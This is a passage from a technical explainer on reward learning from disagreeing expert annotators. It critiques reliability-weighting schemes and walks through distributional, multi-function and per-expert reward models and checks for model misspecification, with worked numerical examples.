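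Scores on automated benchmarks mostly improved. The researchers combined RGPO with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On MultiPref, this raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 78.2% to 77.1%. The win rate doesn't measure whether the people who were outvoted got better answers.

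The HelpSteer2 results are also weak evidence that RGPO identifies reliable people. The dataset does not record who gave each label, so the researchers treated a label's position in the list as the annotator's identity. This produced six "annotators" from a workforce of about 1,000, with reliability scores between 0.479 and 0.699. Performance still improved, but each score combines labels from many people, so it is little evidence of any one person's reliability.

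In their summary for non-specialists, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that "different people may have different standards". But their model has only one true preference per comparison, so an annotator with a different standard can only appear less reliable.

### Specialists who are reliable on part of the task

A single score per expert also hides differences between subjects. Suppose a cardiologist matches the correct ranking on 90% of heart questions and 50% of all others, and a quarter of the questions concern the heart. The overall match rate is 60%. If every pair had a score gap of 1, α would be ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. On heart questions alone it would be ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and on the rest it would be 0. The model would therefore give too little weight to the cardiologist's rankings on heart questions and too much to the others, which are no better than guesses.

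In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) replaced the single number with a function of the two options being compared. They simulated four teachers, each most reliable in a different region of a control task. When the system asked a random teacher each time, the trained policy earned an average of 259 on a walking task and 396 on a pole-balancing task. When it always asked the most reliable teacher, the averages rose to 890 and 756. Each condition had only five runs, and the pole-balancing results varied widely.

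The system was given each teacher's area of expertise in advance, so these figures measure the benefit of having that information but don't show how to learn it. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, 2026) studies how to choose which teacher to ask. Some comparisons also fall outside every teacher's expertise, for example when the two clips come from different teachers' regions. A cardiologist and an oncologist may have the same difficulty judging a cancer drug that strains the heart.

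Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate reliability from the labels. They multiply the score gap by "rationality", a function of the context. Context could include the subject of a question, but in their test on real data it consisted of the annotator's age, education, religion and other personal traits. The data were 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, whose 1,500 participants came from 75 countries.

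Annotators aged 55 to 64 had a rationality 0.283 higher than the baseline group, and those somewhat familiar with language models were 0.203 higher. People in the "other" category for religion were 0.035 lower. Liu and colleagues interpret such differences as showing how reliable people's judgements are. But the model fits one reward function to everyone, so a group with different tastes will also seem less rational. Their method would give a 60-year-old's vote more influence than an identical vote from someone in the baseline age group, perhaps only because the shared reward suits older annotators better.

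### Three careful doctors with negative trust

In a hypothetical panel of ten careful doctors, seven care most about avoiding needless treatment and three care most about not missing a tumour. The two groups choose the same answer on 30% of pairs, such as when one answer leaves out the warning signs, and disagree on the other 70%.

In TriTrust-PBRL, the seven set the direction of the reward. Suppose the learned scores match their ranking and differ by 1 on every pair. Each of the other three doctors then matches the learned ranking 30% of the time. Training stops changing α when the predicted match rate equals the observed one:

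σ(α) = 0.3, so α = ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85

TriTrust-PBRL's rescaling would change the size of this number but not its sign. The same calculation for other match rates gives:

| Expert matches the learned ranking | α | What happens to the expert's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | They count strongly |
| 60% | 0.41 | They count weakly |
| 50% | 0 | They have no effect |
| 30% | −0.85 | They count in reverse |
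| 10% | −2.20 | They count strongly in reverse |

With α at −0.85, a vote for A from one of the three doctors becomes evidence for B, at odds of 7 to 3. On the contested pairs, this turns their dissent into support for the majority, so the ten doctors look unanimous. Standard Bradley-Terry training would at least have recorded the 70/30 split as a gap of 0.85. More strangely, on the pairs where all ten agree, the three doctors' votes count against the answer that everyone prefers.

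Reversing an expert's labels worked in the simulations because that expert wanted the exact opposite of the true reward. The three doctors want fewer missed tumours, which is not the opposite of the true reward. Reversing their votes produces a preference for missing tumours, which none of the ten doctors holds.

α also does not measure skill. If the developer had hired seven doctors who worry most about tumours and three who worry most about needless treatment, the same doctors would receive the opposite signs. A doctor who tosses a coin gets an α of zero, and so does a principled doctor who happens to match the majority half the time. Hosseini and colleagues warn that where values legitimately differ, reversing a dissenter's judgements "could override valid preferences".

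Less extreme methods can fail in a similar way. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another, with some careless labelling in both. As the groups disagreed on more items, the Dawid-Skene method and four other single-answer methods still recovered the majority's view but increasingly lost the minority's. Competence estimates from MACE, a widely used model of this type, had a correlation of 0.58 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.81 for a model that allowed each group its own correct answer. That model had to be told which group each annotator belonged to.

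*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for real annotators. It tested common reliability filters on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers (19 of 123 annotators in one and 40 of 207 in the other). The filters often removed people who disagreed and kept the spammers. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. A filter that looks for erratic labels will miss someone who always clicks "no", particularly if "no" is the most common answer.

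The minority may also be better informed. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicts when the people targeted by an offensive text would judge it differently from most annotators. Members of the targeted group may make up few of the annotators but still be the best judges of whether the text is harmful. A score based on agreement would reduce their influence on the texts where their knowledge matters most.

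### Evidence that does not depend on agreement

Repeating questions would identify the doctor who tosses a coin, but not one who consistently misreads the scale. Questions with known answers can catch both. Shejole and colleagues describe them as the default way many labelling platforms check workers, although they add cost and are not always available. Someone guessing on ten two-option questions would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time.

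The choice of items matters because whoever writes the answer key decides what counts as competence. If the correct answer in the key is that a patient with two weeks of back pain should wait for a scan, Dr Moore fails and Dr Patel passes. A fairer test would use only questions on which both schools of thought agree, such as whether an answer recommends a dangerous dose. If an expert passes those items but still departs from the majority elsewhere, carelessness is unlikely to be the reason. A few of these items would also show whether a learned reward is reversed, without relying on how many experts are in each camp. Hosseini and colleagues leave external checks like this to future work.

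Experts can also be tested on questions whose true values the study team knows or will later learn. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains how Cooke's Classical Model, a method for combining expert forecasts, does this. Experts give a range of plausible values for each question, and their weight depends on how well their ranges fit the truth and how informative those ranges are. An expert who disagrees with all the others can therefore earn the highest weight by being right. The World Health Organization used the method to estimate the sources of foodborne disease, as *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* describes.

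*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that the method's weights did better than equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, but notes that success was measured with the same formula that had set the weights. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated calibration questions that were related to one another. At one level of dependence, 25.5% of well-calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only about 5% should have. With optimised weights, one or two people in a panel of eight received almost all the influence.

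Outcomes can also settle only the factual part of a dispute. Suppose hospital records show that, of every 1,000 early back scans, one finds a tumour in time and 20 lead to needless operations. If Dr Moore had expected ten tumours, the records might change his mind. But he might accept both figures and still prefer the scan, because he thinks saving one life justifies 20 needless operations. His accuracy on calibration questions doesn't show whether he is right about that trade-off. A developer who gave most of the weight to the panel's best forecaster would adopt that person's view of the trade-off along with the forecasts.

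## Can a model represent the disagreement itself?

A standard reward model gives each answer a single number, no matter how a developer weights the experts. An answer that every doctor finds mediocre can get the same score as one that half the doctors admire and half reject. A distributional reward model outputs a distribution of possible scores for each answer, so it can give these two answers the same average but different spreads.

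### A mean and a spread for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions of this idea, which they call distributional preference learning. In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the possible scores follow a bell curve. The predicted chance that a judge prefers A is the chance that a random draw from A's curve is higher than a random draw from B's:

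P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability much as the logistic function does. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. As in Bradley-Terry training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the judge's choice.

If A's mean is 1 point above B's and both have a σ of 0.5, the predicted chance of preferring A is 92%. If both have a σ of 2, it is 64%. One pair is not enough to determine σ, because a gap of 0.25 with a σ of 0.5 also gives 64%. Comparing the same answer with many others provides the evidence, because an answer with a wide spread will often lose to worse answers and beat better ones. Suppose the other answers all have a σ of 0.5. An answer with the same σ will beat answers 2 points worse 99.8% of the time. An answer with a σ of 3 will beat them only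 74% of the time, and it will also beat answers 2 points better 26% of the time.

The categorical version uses a list of evenly spaced scores and gives each answer a probability for every score on the list. It predicts a comparison by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations in which A scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie:

P(A over B) = sum over all scores i and j of p(i | A) × p(j | B) × w

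Here w is 1 if i is higher than j, ½ if they are equal and 0 if i is lower. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual choice. If the possible scores are 0, 1 and 2, the model might give A a 60% chance of a 2 and a 40% chance of a 0, and give B a 100% chance of a 1. It then predicts that 60% of judges will prefer A, and the 40% chance of a 0 represents the other judges' view that A is worse.

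These spreads measure disagreement among the judges rather than a shortage of data, so they do not necessarily shrink as more labels are collected. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' simulation of options numbered from 0 to 1, the method correctly gave wide spreads to the options that divided the judges.

### How much of the variation do the answers explain?

The spreads also give a measure for a whole dataset:

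r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within an answer)

If the answers' means have a variance of 4 and the average variance within an answer is 1, r² is 0.8. If the average variance within an answer is also 4, r² is 0.5. r² resembles the intraclass correlation from the study of three psychiatrists, since both give the share of variation that comes from differences between answers. The remaining share, 1 − r², comes from hidden context.

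Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on an Anthropic dataset of answer comparisons. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. When one reward model learns from both halves, the standard used for each label is hidden context.

| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
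| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the combined data. Pooling the labels did not make any rater more careless, so the drop must come mainly from the conflict between the two standards. But most datasets are not divided by standard, and in those a low r² could equally come from tired raters. The r² values can also be compared only within a version, since 0.53 is the value for a single standard in one version and for two conflicting standards in the other.

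### Spotting divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues wanted a reward model that could flag the pairs on which people strongly disagree. They identified two weaknesses in the mean-and-variance version. First, its loss ignores ties and the strength of a preference. Second, it treats the two scores as independent draws, as if one doctor had judged A and another had judged B. Suppose doctors are divided over scans. Both answers recommend a scan, but A also lists warning signs, and every doctor prefers A. If A's mean score is 1 point higher and both answers have a σ of 3, the formula predicts that only 59% of doctors will prefer A.

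The paper's own version of the model trains on every annotator's label and uses the strength of each preference. A difference in scores of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training fits the predicted share of each label to its actual share among the annotators. If two answers have equal mean scores and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts 38% ties and 13% strong preferences. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% strong preferences. If the labels recorded only which answer was preferred, the prediction would be 50/50 in both cases.

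They also let the two scores be correlated, which reduces the variance of the difference:

variance of the difference = σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2 × ρ × σ(A) × σ(B)

With a correlation ρ of 0.99, the prediction for the two scan answers would rise from 59% to 99%. But Zhang and colleagues set ρ from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. In this example every doctor sees a difference, so that share would be zero and their correction would not help.

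They measured success with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that, given one random pair on which annotators strongly preferred opposite answers and one random pair from the rest, the model rates the first as more divisive. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For models that give each answer a single score, they treated a small gap between the two answers' scores as the sign of a divisive pair. Accuracy in the table is the share of annotators' choices that the model predicted correctly.

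| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Original mean and variance | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| New mean and variance | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Five-level classifier | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

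The classifier predicts the share of annotators who will give an answer each rating from 1 to 5, and treats an answer as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. On each dataset, the best distributional model's AUROC was about 0.16 higher than that of the best Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, so this gap overstates how well the distributional models did. With an AUROC of 0.615, the detector still ranks a divisive pair below a non-divisive one nearly 39% of the time. Each test set contained well under 100 divisive pairs, so every AUROC has a typical error of about 0.04. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, since a single-score reward model with 70 billion parameters had an AUROC of only 0.400 on MultiPref.

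The detector can still save human effort. Zhang and colleagues used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test built from real user requests, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. They found 21 where people might disagree about whether a model should refuse and 8 that were too vague to have a single correct interpretation.

Models trained to predict the spread of ratings tend to understate the extremes. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that predicted variance rose with actual disagreement but clustered in the middle of the range, so the models barely separated moderately disputed items from highly disputed ones. Models that predicted the full set of ratings often tracked disagreement better than models that predicted the variance directly, possibly because the variance models fitted noise in the observed variances.

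### Why comparisons cannot fix the size of the spread

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that comparisons don't uniquely determine the parameters of the mean-and-variance model. Suppose A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both have a σ of 1. The predicted chance of preferring A is Φ(1/√2), or 76%. Multiplying every mean and every σ by 10 gives Φ(10/√200), which is still 76%, so no number of comparisons can show whether the σ values are ten times too large. Adding a constant to every mean also leaves the prediction unchanged.

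Experts compare only answers to the same prompt, so the factor could differ between prompts without changing any prediction. If it did, a wider spread for back scans than for antibiotics would not be evidence that doctors disagree more about scans. A common factor doesn't change r² because it affects both variances equally, but factors or constants that differ between prompts can change it. In practice, one network scores all the prompts, which probably limits such differences, but the labels don't rule them out.

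The bands for ties and slight preferences remove part of the ambiguity by making it possible to detect a wrong scale from the labels. For example, if two answers have equal means, doubling the standard deviation of their difference from 1 to 2 lowers the predicted share of ties from 38% to 20%. A constant added to every mean is still undetectable, because it cancels out of the difference.

The remedy in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* is to judge each answer on its own against two fixed standards, such as "acceptable" and "excellent". Call the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, with τ₂ the higher. The share of judges who pass the answer at each threshold is

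q₁ = Φ((μ − τ₁) / σ) and q₂ = Φ((μ − τ₂) / σ)

Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers for which Φ gives q₁ and q₂. Then μ − τ₁ = σ × z₁ and μ − τ₂ = σ × z₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes μ:

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σ × z₁

If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of judges pass an answer at the lower threshold and 16% at the higher one, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ about −1. The spread is 2/2 = 1 and the mean is −1 + 1 = 0. If the passing rates are instead 60% and 40%, z₁ is 0.253 and z₂ is −0.253, so the spread is 2/0.507, or about 4, and the mean is again 0. The share of judges who place the answer between the thresholds is 68% in the first case but only 20% in the second, where 40% find the answer unacceptable and 40% find it excellent.

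Small panels give unstable results. If 6 of 10 experts pass an answer at the lower threshold and 4 at the higher one, the estimated spread is about 4. If one more expert passes it at the lower threshold, the estimate falls to 2.6, and if one fewer does, it rises to 7.9. Training a network on many answers would partly reduce this instability. The experts must also share a standard for "acceptable", because a strict doctor and a lenient one would widen the estimated spread even if they ranked every answer identically.

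The researchers tested the method using threshold labels based on model scores instead of expert judgements. They took a single quality score for each answer from another reward model, Skywork, or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, then set two cutoffs on that score to produce the labels. They used the experts' split votes only in the comparisons.

After training on MultiPref, the model with thresholds reached between 78.4% and 82.1% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, depending on the source of the threshold labels. The same model without thresholds reached 73.2%, and the best Bradley-Terry model reached 75.9%. On PPE-P, which tests agreement with human preferences, the version with threshold labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% of a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels. When trained on HelpSteer3, all three versions with thresholds beat the baselines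 on both benchmarks, by 0.5 to 4.4 percentage points.

The baselines received no threshold labels, so part of the gain may come from copying a stronger judge of quality. A single score per answer also contains no information about how much experts disagree. The proof shows that two thresholds would reveal the spread of expert opinion if experts supplied the judgements, but the experiments don't test this.

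### Opinions with several peaks

The two-threshold formula fails when opinion divides most cleanly. If half the doctors score an answer at +4 and half at −4, the same 50% pass it at both thresholds. Both z₁ and z₂ are then 0, so the formula divides by zero. A bell curve has only one peak, which here would be at 0, where no doctor's opinion lies.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, use a technique from image generation to avoid choosing the shape of the score distribution in advance. They add random noise to a known score and train a small network to predict that noise from the noisy score and a language model's representation of the prompt and answer. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Each run gives one possible score, and 32 runs give a distribution that can have any number of peaks.

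They compared these distributions with HelpSteer2's individual ratings, using three measures of distance. One was the Wasserstein distance, the average distance ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the model's Wasserstein distance was 0.804, against 1.030 for a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall mix of ratings for every answer. For correctness, the model again had the smaller Wasserstein distance, but the baseline did slightly better on the other two measures.

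The model also produced several peaks more often when people disagreed:

| Human ratings of helpfulness | Model's scores form several peaks |
|---|---|
| At most 1 point apart | 37.6% |
| At least 2 points apart | 55.5% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

The model predicted several peaks more often for polarised answers, as it should, but it also did so for more than a third of the answers on which people nearly agreed, and failed to do so for more than a third of the polarised ones. Wang and colleagues also found separate clusters in the human ratings for 28% of answers. Some of the gaps between clusters could be due to chance, because each answer had so few ratings.

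Data that contains only comparisons has no known scores to add noise to, so the researchers made up targets of 0.5 for the preferred answer and −0.5 for the rejected one. An answer that everyone agrees is mediocre would receive the high target when compared with poor answers and the low target when compared with excellent ones. The model could therefore learn two peaks where there is no disagreement.

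### Several reward functions at once

A developer can also train a small set of complete reward functions, each with its own consistent ranking, instead of learning a spread for each answer. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of functions that rank one above the other equals the share of annotators who prefer it. No single set of scores could fit the votes of the earlier panel of five, but two reward functions fit them exactly. One ranks the answers A, B, C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4.

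A small set of reward functions is enough if the match can be approximate. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators, one per function, the share of functions preferring A would estimate the true share with a mean squared error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted mean squared error. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

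The practical method trains one reward model at a time. Each new model fits the part of the vote shares that the existing models get wrong, and the method then readjusts all the weights. The measure of fit treats a single model as predicting 100% for whichever answer it scores higher. By that measure, two to four models matched the votes on four datasets better than any single model could. If the measure used the model's probability instead, a Bradley-Terry model that predicts 60% for a 60/40 pair would have no error on that pair. The stronger argument for using several reward models is that a developer can train a separate policy on each one, and each policy will follow a coherent view.

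### Who agrees with whom?

A spread for each answer does not show whether the same experts dissent every time. Suppose that on each of two questions, 40% of doctors reject the majority's answer. The spreads are the same whether the dissenters are the same doctors both times or entirely different ones, but a policy that follows the majority would overrule 40% of doctors twice in the first case and 80% of doctors once each in the second.

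The missing information can matter even for a single prompt. Suppose half the doctors want a patient to wait, and the other half want a scan but do not mind whether it is a CT or an MRI. Every pair of options then splits 50/50. The table shows three descriptions that fit those comparisons perfectly, with the share of doctors who would choose each option first under each description.

| Description | CT | MRI | Wait |
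|---|---|---|---|
| Equal means and spreads, with unrelated opinions of each option | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two equally weighted functions, one ranking MRI, CT, wait and the other the reverse | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| One function for each school of doctors | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Only the last row is right. The second row is a pairwise-calibrated set, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons alone cannot show which answer people would choose first from a larger group. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. When scores follow bell curves, asking people to pick the best of three options can identify how the scores vary together, but asking them to compare two cannot.

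Linking labels to the people who gave them also helps. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each person follows their own version of the Bradley-Terry model or a similar model. It proves that a broad class of methods cannot reliably estimate from anonymous comparisons how much the score gap between two answers varies from person to person. Pairs of labels from the same person are enough to estimate this variation, even if nothing else is known about that person. Distributional preference learning gets a spread from anonymous data only by making extra assumptions, such as that the two scores are independent.

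Even a well-estimated spread can have several causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that an anonymous 50/50 split could come from annotators who answer at random, two camps with firm opposing views, or annotators who see a tie but have to choose. Asking the same annotator repeatedly separates lasting disagreement from random answers, and letting annotators abstain reveals ties. They tested this only on simulated data.

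Response times may also be informative, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices and times together can reveal an anonymous group's average preference, which choices alone cannot. The proof assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, but experts reading long answers may differ in caution as well as reading speed.

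### A separate score for each expert or school

If a developer records who gave each label, they can train a separate reward function for each expert. An early medical example is *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), which modelled individual doctors diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. It then learned how much weight to give each doctor, in some versions separately for each case. This improved diagnosis compared with training on the majority's label or on the overall distribution of labels. The aim was to find one correct diagnosis, but a developer could also keep the models separate to see where the doctors differ.

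The main drawback of learning a reward function for each person is the amount of data required. MultiPref's annotators gave about 220 labels each on average, while developers commonly use tens of thousands to train one reward model. When Huang and colleagues estimated a single reliability score for each of these annotators, the lowest scores came mainly from people who had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. A complete reward function for each person would need many more labels than a single score does.

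Grouping experts into schools gives each reward function more labels. Shirali and colleagues suggest training one reward model per group, relabelling the data with the models' average score, and training a single policy on the result. This uses every label, but the developer has to train and store several models. They also prove that, with more than three groups, any method that skips the reward model and is guaranteed to find the best policy for the average reward must discard every pair on which the groups disagree. If ten groups were each equally likely to choose either answer, they would all agree on only about 2 pairs in 1,000.

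The groups also have to reflect real differences in preference. Halpern and colleagues object that demographic traits explain only part of people's preferences, and that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Professional outlook may be a better way to group experts, but the developer would have to infer it from the labels or ask the experts about it.

Even a separate model for each expert may not capture why two of them agree. Suppose two doctors both reject every answer that recommends a CT scan, one because scans lead to needless operations and the other because CT involves radiation. Their labels are identical, so their reward models will be too. If a later answer recommends an MRI, which involves no radiation, the first doctor will reject it and the second may not, but both models will make the same prediction.

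## How can a system notice feedback it cannot explain?

Suppose the doctor who worries about radiation judges 20 more answers, rejecting all 15 that recommend a CT scan and approving all five that recommend an MRI. The system interpreting these judgements considers only two possible goals: avoiding needless operations, which counts against every scan, and catching tumours early, which counts in favour of every scan. It also assumes that a doctor's judgements match the doctor's goal 80% of the time. Avoiding operations fits 15 of the judgements and catching tumours fits five, so the odds in favour of avoiding operations are 4¹⁰, or more than a million to one. But that goal gives the wrong prediction for every MRI, and neither goal reflects the doctor's actual concern about radiation.

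Misspecification means that none of the goals or judge models a system considers is close to the truth. Calculating the posterior over these candidates more precisely would not reveal the problem, so the system needs a separate measure of how well its best explanation fits the feedback.

### Why a posterior can be confident and wrong

The probabilities in a posterior add up to 1, so a candidate that fits the data badly still gains probability if the others fit worse. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates near the candidates closest to the truth. Distance from the truth here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a candidate predicts the data than the truth would.

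The closest candidate may still be a poor guide. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) points out that the effect of a false model on the quantity a researcher cares about can range "from non-existent to profound". In the example, avoiding operations is a good stand-in for the doctor's goal as long as every scan is a CT scan. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that a posterior remains meaningful under a false model if one accepts its measure of fit, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the observations. That measure does not account for the harm a wrong goal would do.

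*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) explains that a system can become confident in one candidate explanation even when all the candidates are equally bad. Suppose a profession divides evenly between answers A and B, but a system assumes that one is better and that each expert has an 80% chance of picking it. A random sample of 100 experts will split 53 to 47, or more unevenly, about 62% of the time. The system would then put the odds that the majority's answer is better at 4,096 to 1 or higher, and a different sample of 100 experts could make it equally sure of the other answer.

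### Inferring the goal and the fit together

A similar problem arises when people correct robots by hand. Someone may push a robot arm away from their body when the robot's goals involve only its distance from a table and a laptop. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the robot should also infer how well any of its goals explains the push. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations.

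Bobu and colleagues build on methods that fix β, the person's reliability, in advance. They instead infer β together with the goal θ, and call it situational confidence. As in the earlier formula for choices, the chance of a push is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost depends on the goal. Doubling all the costs and halving β would leave these probabilities unchanged, so they fix the overall size of each goal's weights to make the β values comparable.

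For example, suppose the robot considers two goals and three possible pushes:

| Push | Cost if the goal is to stay near the table | Cost if the goal is to avoid the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Down towards the table | 0 | 2 |
| Away from the person's body | 1 | 1 |
| Away from the laptop | 2 | 0 |

Each goal starts at 50%, and β is equally likely to be 0 or 5. The person pushes the arm away from their body. If β is 5, the chance of that push under either goal is

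exp(−5) / (1 + exp(−5) + exp(−10)) = 0.0067

If β is 0, it is one in three. The two goals therefore stay level, while the probability that β is 5 falls from 50% to

0.0067 / (0.0067 + 0.3333) = 2%

With β fixed at 5, the robot would also end where it began, with each goal at 50%, and would have no sign that anything was missing. If the person had pushed straight down instead, the probability of the table goal would have risen to 80%, and the probability that β is 5 would have risen to 60%.

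When β is low, the robot automatically learns less. At β = 0, a push is equally likely under every goal, so it doesn't change the goals' probabilities. The robot can also flag the push if the most likely β is below a chosen threshold for every goal. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone should then stop and ask for clarification, while an assistive robot could ignore the push and carry on.

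They tried the method on demonstrations from 12 people, using 19 possible goals and nine values of β. When people guided the arm away from the laptop, a feature in the robot's model, ten of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the correct goal. When people kept the arm away from their bodies, a feature missing from the model, β was low and no goal stood out.

### Learning less from a puzzling push

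Calculating the full posterior takes too long while someone is pushing a moving arm. The robot therefore compares the person's effort with the smallest effort that would have produced the same change in the features it knows:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (effort used − smallest sufficient effort))

Effort is the squared size of the push, k is its number of dimensions (seven for an arm with seven joints), and λ sets the weight given to effort. With λ = 1, an effort of 10 gives a β of 3.5 if 9 would have been enough, and 0.5 if 3 would have been enough. Someone who pushes mostly sideways and happens to lower the arm gets a low β, because a straight downward push would have lowered it with less effort.

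From earlier test pushes, the researchers know which values of β are typical when the robot does or doesn't know the feature that someone is correcting. The robot uses this to set a weight w between 0 and 1 and then updates its goal:

change in θ = −α × w × change in the features

Here α is the size of a full update. The standard method always uses w = 1.

For their user study, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people who had never used the robot, ten of them with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup to a table, either too high or at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot could represent the relevant feature in one task but not in another. Every participant used both methods in random order, without knowing how they worked. The researchers first showed them the desired path, so everyone was teaching the same goal.

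| Measure | Robot knew the feature | Robot did not know the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired behaviour (regret) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the learned weights | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but no significant difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. This is expected, because a robot that does not represent the cup's angle cannot learn to keep the cup upright. The new method helped by stopping the robot from changing its height in response to pushes meant to correct the angle. Both papers report the same study, so the evidence comes from a single group of 12 people.

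### What a high or low β can hide

A robot can misinterpret a demonstration if it knows about a different goal that would also explain the movement. In another of Bobu and colleagues' tests, the person started in a different position, and some demonstrations that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot confidently inferred that the goal was to avoid the laptop.

The researchers consider this problem fundamental, and it gets worse as models become more flexible. A model with three features fails visibly when someone cares about a fourth, but a more expressive model can almost always fit a few inputs with some goal, so only many varied inputs can expose the mistake. Reward models based on language models are far more flexible than the robot's model, so a good fit to a few thousand labels is weak evidence that they have captured the experts' reasons.

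Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β is also ambiguous: it can mean either that the robot is missing the person's goal or that its model of how people choose is wrong. When people showed the robot how to keep a cup near the table, most of them lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured moving it down to the table at once. Their demonstrations therefore looked poor even though the robot knew the right feature, but combining all 12 recovered the goal.

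When several experts give feedback, disagreement can also lower the system's estimate of β. Suppose Dr Patel prefers waiting and Dr Moore prefers a scan. Waiting is better by 1 point under one goal, and a scan is better by 1 point under another. If the system assumes that the doctors share a goal, the probability it assigns to β being 5 rather than 0 falls from 50% to about 3%. Each doctor's choice fits one of the goals perfectly, so the system could explain the feedback if it allowed each doctor a separate goal instead of pooling their labels.

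### Checking the judge model against the votes

A developer can also check whether the assumed judge model would produce the votes that experts actually gave. The earlier vote of 200 to 100 gave odds of 4¹⁰⁰ in favour of A, assuming 80% reliability. If that assumption were right, the 300 judgements should include about 240 for the better option, with a standard deviation of

√(300 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 6.9

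The actual 200 is almost six standard deviations below the model's prediction, so the model is wrong. Either the experts are less reliable than the developer assumed, or they do not all apply the same standard.

Estimating the reliability from the votes hides the conflict, because a model fitted to the vote total cannot then be tested against that same total. The best-fitting reliability is two-thirds, which predicts 200 votes for the better option, plus or minus 8, so the model passes the check perfectly. It still puts the odds in favour of A at 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, to 1.

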